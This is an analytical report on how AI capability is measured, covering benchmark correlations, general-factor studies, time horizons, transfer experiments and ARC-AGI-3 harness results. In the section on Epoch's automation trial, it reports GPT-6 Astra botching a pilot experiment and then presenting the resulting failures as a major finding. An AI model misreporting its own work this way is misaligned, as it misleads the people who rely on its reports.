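A comparison of human and driverless crash rates has to use similar roads, because motorway miles are safer than city miles. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while driverless car companies in the United States must report them, so comparing injuries is fairer than comparing minor damage.

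In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January of that year, with those of human drivers. They took the human rates from the cities where Waymo operates and adjusted them for the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company was assessing itself, but the crash reports are public, and no plausible error in the human baseline would explain reductions this large.

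A record of that length is too short to compare death rates, because road deaths are rare. The United States has recently had about 1.26 per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives *M* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is roughly 3/*M* per mile, so it would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that it beats the national average.

Waymo chooses where its cars operate and maps the streets beforehand, so even a safe record in these cities does not show a general ability to drive. A human taxi driver can take a passenger to an unfamiliar town without such preparation.

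Robots depend even more on familiar surroundings. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, but mostly in limited settings. Warehouse work is among the most suitable, since a company can arrange the building to suit the robot. Robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled environments. A repairer may also work in a different home every day, and those homes are not arranged for robots.

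Cost also limits the use of robots. Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with human labour on price for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling at their past rate. A forecast that long is very uncertain, particularly because better software could make the same machines more useful.

General-purpose models may provide some of that software. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes the test as simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 is better known for writing code, so its ability to do these tasks at all is notable. But simulated objects have exactly the weight and friction that a programmer gave them, so the score is a poor guide to how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

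### From separate tasks to a whole occupation

A simple way to estimate whether AI could do a job is to multiply its chances of success at each step. If a job has *n* steps, and the system completes each with probability *p*, the chance of completing all of them is:

*P* = *p*ⁿ

If a system has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps, its chance *P* of completing the whole job is only 36%, so it can be good at every task and still be unreliable at the job. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Success in freelance work does not fall steadily as projects get longer, as it would if the formula held. A worker can notice a mistake and fix it, and one step that a system cannot do at all matters more than many small risks.

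Employees of Epoch AI tested models on their own jobs, including planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements set for a human employee's work. Yet the organisation would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The missing 35% included some of the most important parts. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like this ruins the experiment, however good the code and charts are. Someone with enough expertise to catch it still has to check the work, so the time AI saves may be much less than 65%.

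Tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out much of this difficulty, because somebody has already defined the task and collected the files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores to go with more useful AI, but argue that even very high scores would not show that AI can take over whole professions. An architect, for example, also has to find out what a client wants, notice when a request breaks a building rule, and take responsibility for the result years later.

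AI can still take over individual tasks quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work, though its researchers still decide which charts to make.

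## Correlations across benchmarks: one ability or many?

Language models that score higher than others in mathematics usually score higher in programming and science too. A high score in one field is much stronger evidence about performance in untested fields if a single underlying ability produces all these results than if developers trained each skill separately. Researchers have tried to determine which explanation is correct using statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

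### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Old and new models rarely have a useful benchmark in common. Every early model would score zero on a test hard enough for the latest models, and the early tests are now saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index works around this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single ability and each benchmark a single difficulty, both on the same scale. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is then:

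score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_m is the model's ability and *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope α_b is large, meaning a small gain in ability brings a big gain in score. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it 95%.

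A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they had to choose a zero point and a unit. They used an old language test called WinoGrande to set both. On that scale the original GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The index that Epoch AI now publishes combines 41 benchmarks and uses different units.

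On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation, although the method had been fitted to those same scores. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that used pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

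The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the distances come from the choice of the logistic curve. Under this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, but other curves with different spacing can fit the scores equally well. Replacing each model's index with its rank makes little difference, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

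### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI also gives the number as 15), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were abilities that had developed independently, the gap should be much larger.

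The correlation for a single pair of benchmarks can be unreliable, because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.7 or more by luck about 12% of the time. The median of more than a hundred pairs is more reliable, but averaging does not remove a more serious problem, which is that the models span several years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, so scores on benchmarks that cover a long period will appear to agree.

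Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Epoch AI filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which may have made this component look somewhat stronger than it is.

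The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains its name, "Claudiness".

### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each need separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Scores on most benchmarks would rise together in both worlds.

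Suppose a developer releases four models in succession and tests each on two skills.

| Model | Skill A | Skill B | Shared trend | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 21 | 20 | +2 | +1 |
| Second | 38 | 37 | 40 | −2 | −3 |
| Third | 58 | 63 | 60 | −2 | +3 |
| Fourth | 82 | 79 | 80 | +2 | −1 |

The correlation between the two skills is 0.99, but both rise by 20 points per model. Once that trend is removed, the correlation is zero, because the products of the last two columns (2, 6, −6 and −2) sum to zero. A model that is unusually good at skill A for its generation is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at skill B, so two teams working separately on the two skills could have produced these scores.

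These results are just as compatible with the deep explanation. If a single ability had risen in equal steps, that ability would be the trend, and subtracting it would leave only noise. Removing the trend therefore shows that the 0.99 correlation contains little independent evidence, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Comparing only models of the same age would remove the trend but not differences in size, and larger models do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in the scores of openly available models appears to largely reflect size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately fit the scores better without that factor. This doesn't rule out a general ability either, since making a model larger may be one way to produce it.

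Evidence other than benchmark scores is more useful. Epoch AI took Claudiness as a slight sign of a contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. That argument looks much weaker now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic may have trained its later models on mathematics as well. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was a stronger sign. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if making a model better at coding reliably made it better at accounting.

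The result of Tu's test on protein sequences also looks contingent. The latest Claude models could continue an unfamiliar protein sequence, while rival models that matched them in most other fields hardly could. But Epoch AI recalls that early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Models probably have both a broad ability that comes from general training and many skills that developers have to train individually. Training a model on one skill and testing it on another can measure the balance between the two more directly.

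### One factor or three?

Factor analysis is a close relative of principal component analysis, and psychologists use it to study human intelligence. In the simplest version, a model's score on a test depends on one hidden quantity, the general factor:

*x*_mb = λ_b × *g*_m + *e*_mb

Here *x*_mb is model *m*'s score on test *b*, in standard deviations from the average, and *g*_m is the model's level on the general factor. The loading λ_b is how strongly the test is linked to the factor, and *e*_mb is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores on that test that the factor explains.

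*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) both applied the technique to language models but found different numbers of factors.

| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 | 1,232 |
| Tests | 27 varied language tasks | 22, including 19 subjects from MMLU |
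| Average correlation between tests | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Factors | Comprehension, reasoning and language modelling | One general factor |
| Variance explained | 82% | 85% |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Ilić's tests were mostly exam questions in one format, and he dropped the subjects on which too many models scored no better than chance. His general factor accounted for 96% of the variation in the marketing questions but only 32% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Burnell's tasks included several that measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at predicting text and better at reasoning, so a single factor could not describe both.

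The three factors are not well established. The analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the researchers acknowledged, although a second method gave similar factors. The sample also included many closely related models, such as five versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. The smallest version predicted text so badly that it scored −4.00 on the language-modelling factor, while no model from another family scored below −0.70. With only 29 models, a few cases like this can strongly affect the results.

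In a later version, Ilić and a co-author used a more varied set of 12 tests on 591 models, and the general factor's share fell to 66%, still more than the 40–50% typical of human intelligence tests. They did not find the four separate abilities they had expected, but did find a smaller factor for reading and general knowledge. They declined to call the general factor "artificial general intelligence" because none of the tests covered spatial ability.

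The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who favour a different approach, has a more basic objection to all such studies. Factor analysis can detect only abilities on which the models differ, so an ability that every model in the sample has, or that none has, produces no factor. For example, if all the models read clocks equally badly, the analysis would not reveal the problem. The factors may also change as new AI models arrive every few months, whereas human abilities have a fairly stable structure, which lets psychologists build on earlier results.

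### Adding people to the scale

Comparing models with people reveals some of these shared weaknesses. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, whereas many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both people and models.

In September 2026 researchers extended the Epoch method to four abilities and included groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and a test-taker's expected score depends on whether its weighted sum is high enough for that benchmark, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than the single scale did.

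They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled non-specialists |
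| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated language tests | Unknown, because nobody had run the main tests on recent models |

The science result is less impressive than it sounds. On one chemistry test, human experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers suspect that such tests mainly reward remembering facts from a whole discipline, which is a small part of doing science.

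The four abilities were also inferred from little data. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for the average test-taker, and many different arrangements of abilities could explain them. At first, repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of abilities. The researchers then required the analysis to rate experts at least as high as skilled non-specialists on every ability, and a committee at least as high as its members. They also nudged it to rate each new release in a family of models above the last.

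With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were below the average person on fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group on agentic tasks. Both sets of runs fitted the scores equally well. So the case for more than one ability is good, but the number four and the exact comparison with people depend on choices that cannot be checked against the data.

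### Rating what each task demands

The ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) team chooses the abilities in advance instead of searching for hidden factors. They drew up 18 scales for such things as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, with written criteria for each level. They then rate every question in a benchmark on all 18. A question might need a lot of chemistry, a little arithmetic and almost no insight into other people's minds.

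A model's profile is a set of scores worked out from its results. Its score for chemistry, for example, is the level up to which it usually succeeds and above which it usually fails. Comparing the profile with the demands of a new question gives a prediction of whether the model will get it right. The ratings also show what a benchmark tests, and for most of the 14 benchmarks the team checked, this differed a good deal from what the designers had claimed.

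The team tested the predictions on 15 models. For each model, it measured how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the predictions scored 88% on new questions from familiar tasks and 85% on tasks left out of the predictor's training data. Across all 15 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 73% to 85%. The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over between benchmarks. But all 15 models date from before March 2025, when the team first posted its results, and the team says the scales need updating for the much stronger models released since.

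Models can have a strong general factor and still have very uneven profiles, because a correlation measures how models compare with each other, not how good they are at each task. If the scores for skill B in the earlier example were ten times lower (2.1, 3.7, 6.3 and 7.9), the correlation with skill A would still be 0.99, although the fourth model would be good at one skill and hopeless at the other. A general factor is therefore poor evidence that a model can do any particular thing. The ADeLe Team also goes too far in arguing that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their profiles are jagged.

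### Time horizons in different fields

METR's time horizon is another attempt to sum up ability in one number, but in units that people understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time that humans typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, the estimated chance of success is:

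*P* = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

This is Epoch's formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. METR's typical value for the slope β was about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

Two well-known charts of AI progress look very different, although the results behind them are much the same. The Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have risen more and more steeply. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to repeated doubling of the horizon. They estimate that the usual yearly gain in the index corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon.

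The time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it will be for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. All of these tasks came from software and related work, so its performance was uneven even within one field.

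AI ability varies widely across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons, meaning how long a task takes people when models succeed at it about half the time. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and software, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure differently, took about 20 months to double. Many of the human times were estimates, and METR warned that any single result was noisy.

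The similar growth rates fit both of Epoch's explanations, since developers could have been raising one ability or many at once. The gaps in level are harder to reconcile with a purely deep world, where a model's horizon in mathematics should be a fair guide to its horizon with a mouse and keyboard. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap, though. Researchers who built one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks, which could spoil a task that the model otherwise understood.

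In some fields the measure does not work. Longer videos take longer to watch, but questions about them are hardly any harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures would give a horizon of more than 16 hours, which would be a poor measure of how well the model understands video.

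By May 2026 METR's software tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on longer and harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

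The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models remained weaker at these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failed test designs are more surprising, because the best models can already write and run the code for such a test. The models probably failed at deciding what was worth measuring.

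## Transfer and unfamiliar tasks: controlled experiments

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether a model has one broad ability or many separately trained skills, but experiments can test this more directly. Researchers train a single model on mathematics alone and measure how its programming performance changes. Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of task has on performance at another.

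*A Generalist Agent* (Reed and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, an early many-task network that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato had trained on examples of 604 tasks, so its successes alone could not show whether it had learned anything broader than 604 separate skills. Controlled experiments are needed to test that.

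### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to copy a larger Qwen model's worked solutions, limited to those with correct answers. The other wrote its own solutions and was trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct final answers. Both used the same problems, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

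The two versions improved about equally at mathematics. Their average on four tests rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with copying and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. On the tests outside mathematics, only the version trained with reinforcement learning improved. Its score on a programming test rose from 29.7 to 40.6, while copying lowered the score to 21.9. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as tests of following instructions, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 with copying.

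The gain from reinforcement learning on other kinds of reasoning looks even larger, with the average score across four tests rising from 30.2 to 51.0. But more than half of that gain comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3 for the same untrained model. The model could probably already plan fairly well, and the first team's score was too low because of how they ran or marked the test. The average gain on the other three tests is 9.5 points, which is still substantial.

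Cheng's team also repeated the experiment on a second model, Google's Gemma 3. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

| Test | Qwen: before | Copying | Reinforcement learning | Gemma: before | Copying | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
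| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's scores on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and lowered them on six. It raised Gemma's scores on four and lowered them on ten. Gemma is a weak test of transfer because it had little improvement to carry over: its mathematics scores rose by only about 2 points on average, compared with 12 for Qwen.

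Copying did more damage, lowering ten of the 14 scores for Qwen and all 14 for Gemma. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Both models fell to zero on one set of science questions, yet the same version of Qwen gained nearly 14 points on GPQA Diamond. On the first set, Qwen may have written such long solutions that it reached the length limit before answering, or it may have answered in a form the marking program did not recognise.

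Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its score on a set of programming contests from 23.6 to 30.2, but its tool use stayed well below where it had started. This favours the contingent explanation for at least some skills, since a developer who wanted good tool use would have had to train for it.

### Why some skills carry over

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after reinforcement learning. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and grouped the answers by strategy, such as working through every case or reducing the problem to an equation. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

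Their explanation is that the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that training mostly changes the choice. If π(*z*) is the probability of choosing strategy *z*, and *r*(*z*) is the chance that it then gives the right answer, the model's chance of success is:

*P* = Σ π(*z*) × *r*(*z*)

Suppose a model uses strategies A and B equally often. On a new task, A works 80% of the time and B works 20% of the time, so the model succeeds half the time. If mathematics training makes it choose A 90% of the time, its success rate on the new task rises to 74%. On another task, where the success rates of A and B are reversed, the model's success rate falls from 50% to 26%. The model has transferred a skill to one task and appears to have forgotten another, although it carries out both strategies as well as before.

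*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) supports the idea that strategies matter. Researchers trained models on problems that shared either a topic or a solution method with the test problems. Sharing the method gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in one experiment and 14.3 in another. The same-topic problems looked more like the test problems, so similar wording alone does not explain the advantage.

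If training mainly changes which strategy a model tries first, the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the trained Qwen was right on 33% of single attempts and the original on 16%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original solved 90% of the problems and the trained model 83%. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle outside mathematics, the trained model still did better after 1,024 attempts, solving 51% of the problems while the original solved 34%. A change in which strategies the model tries first could also explain this result, if it made a rare but useful strategy common enough to appear in those attempts.

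These experiments are moderately encouraging for systems meant to handle many tasks. A model can gain several skills from training on one, especially through reinforcement learning, but nobody can yet predict reliably which skills will improve and which will suffer. The experiments are poor evidence of quick learning, since Cheng's team ran 200 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or more than 1.6 million attempts in all. Both base models are small and date from 2025, so transfer in the largest models of late 2026 may differ.

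### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet set out a definition of quick learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Simplified, his formula is an average over tasks:

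intelligence ≈ average of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

A system does not score highly under this definition for skill alone, because a developer can produce skill through enormous amounts of practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to compare people and machines fairly by relying only on basic ideas such as objects and counting. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

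ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This is close to the test of newly generated games that Schaul and colleagues sketched in 2011. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes, so a program that tries everything does badly. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

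ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An earlier version used the second-best human result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, since in at least one level an unlucky first choice could rule out the best route.

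People can solve all the games, but an average person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put the average human tester at about 48% on the public games. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low figure, although it used the official records of play.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on the games rose quickly. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The table shows later results, with costs for the run that ARC Prize published in detail.

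| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time.

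With the memory features and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the run cost more than human testers would have. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. At those rates, the $18,817 spent on the run would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games.

Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard for an open-weight model running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested hypotheses about the rules by trying short sequences of actions, and kept files recording which ones it had confirmed or ruled out. The model had no training on the test games, so whatever it learned about a particular game came from playing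 it.

### Was it the model or the set-up?

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence, and critics soon questioned the score behind that claim. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

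Constantin's correction is right, but the headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar memory features, so those features alone cannot explain Astra's score. People also remember their earlier thoughts while they play, so the version with memory is the more natural comparison with humans. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and now publishes both scores.

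In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a broader objection from independent researchers and benchmark creators, who said Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. Prompt optimisation means adjusting the instructions until a model does well on a test. If someone had put hints about the games into the instructions, the test would no longer measure whether the model could discover the rules. But the difference ARC Prize documents between its two runs is in memory, not hints. The Decoder had earlier quoted a defence of such settings as acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", and ARC Prize had published Astra's settings and cost in September.

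A more elaborate harness can contribute much more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. The games were public, and the method raised the score by rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result. Still, much of the improvement must have come from the strategy of experimenting like a physicist, which people had supplied. Astra built compact models of the games in its own notes, without a harness that prompted it to do so.

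### How far the games test quick learning

Hassabis had said that language models could not learn a new game. They now can, at least for games of this size, which is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn quickly. But the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts the actions a model takes within a game but not its prior experience, which may include millions of pages about games and an unknown amount of practice on similar puzzles. Human players also have prior experience, but much less of it.

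The tasks are also games. ARC Prize calls them "video-game-like environments", and their rules never change and involve no chance. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who disagree and may never find out whether a decision was right. Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Learning quickly has limits even among games. Astra mastered these puzzles, but its StarCraft programs rarely beat the best human-written ones.

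ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Faisal reports that the organization plans a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Agents that build their own tools

A general-purpose model can write a specialised program to do a task instead of doing it directly, much as an accountant builds a spreadsheet instead of adding up columns by hand. ARC Prize saw Astra do this when it could run code during the games. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program checked the predictions against the actual game. These programs would be of little use outside that maze, but the same model could write different ones for the next game.

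Google has used this approach on research problems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the computer runs each new version, and the agent keeps the best as starting points for further changes. As in AlphaZero's self-play, a score takes the place of a teacher, but the result is a program that engineers can inspect and use without the model.

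AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, which freed an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It made part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

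A related Google system writes software for analysing scientific data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system explores a branching tree of programs, returning to the most promising branches, and can draw on ideas from published research. In biology, the system produced 40 methods for combining single-cell measurements that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. In epidemiology, 14 of its models predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The COVID-19 comparison was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than forecasts issued before the outcome. The system also did well on satellite images, zebrafish brain activity and difficult integrals.

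These fields have little in common, so the results are good evidence of breadth, in the sense of handling many different tasks. Whether they count as quick learning depends on what one measures. The agent needs no new training when it moves from cells to hospital admissions, but it may test hundreds or thousands of programs before it finds a good one. Someone also has to supply a score for comparing the programs. Without a reliable score, trying more programs helps much less. For example, coding agents that predicted protein structures without AlphaFold could hardly tell their better attempts from their worse ones.

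## Surveys of AI achievements: what to count and what is missing

A survey of AI achievements gathers results from many fields so that readers can judge how widely AI now works. Its conclusion depends heavily on how the entries are chosen. Someone who collects company announcements will find success almost everywhere, because companies seldom announce failures, while someone who starts from a list of household chores will find very little.

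### How existing surveys choose their entries

The simplest way to survey AI achievements is to list whatever seems impressive. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, keeps a list of "noteworthy" capabilities, last updated in January 2024. Of the roughly 50 entries, 12 concern games, three biology and two mathematics. None covers weather forecasting, although the forecasting model GraphCast had appeared by then. Nearly every entry is a success. Even the entry on strategies that let people beat the best Go programs is there because researchers used machine learning to find them.

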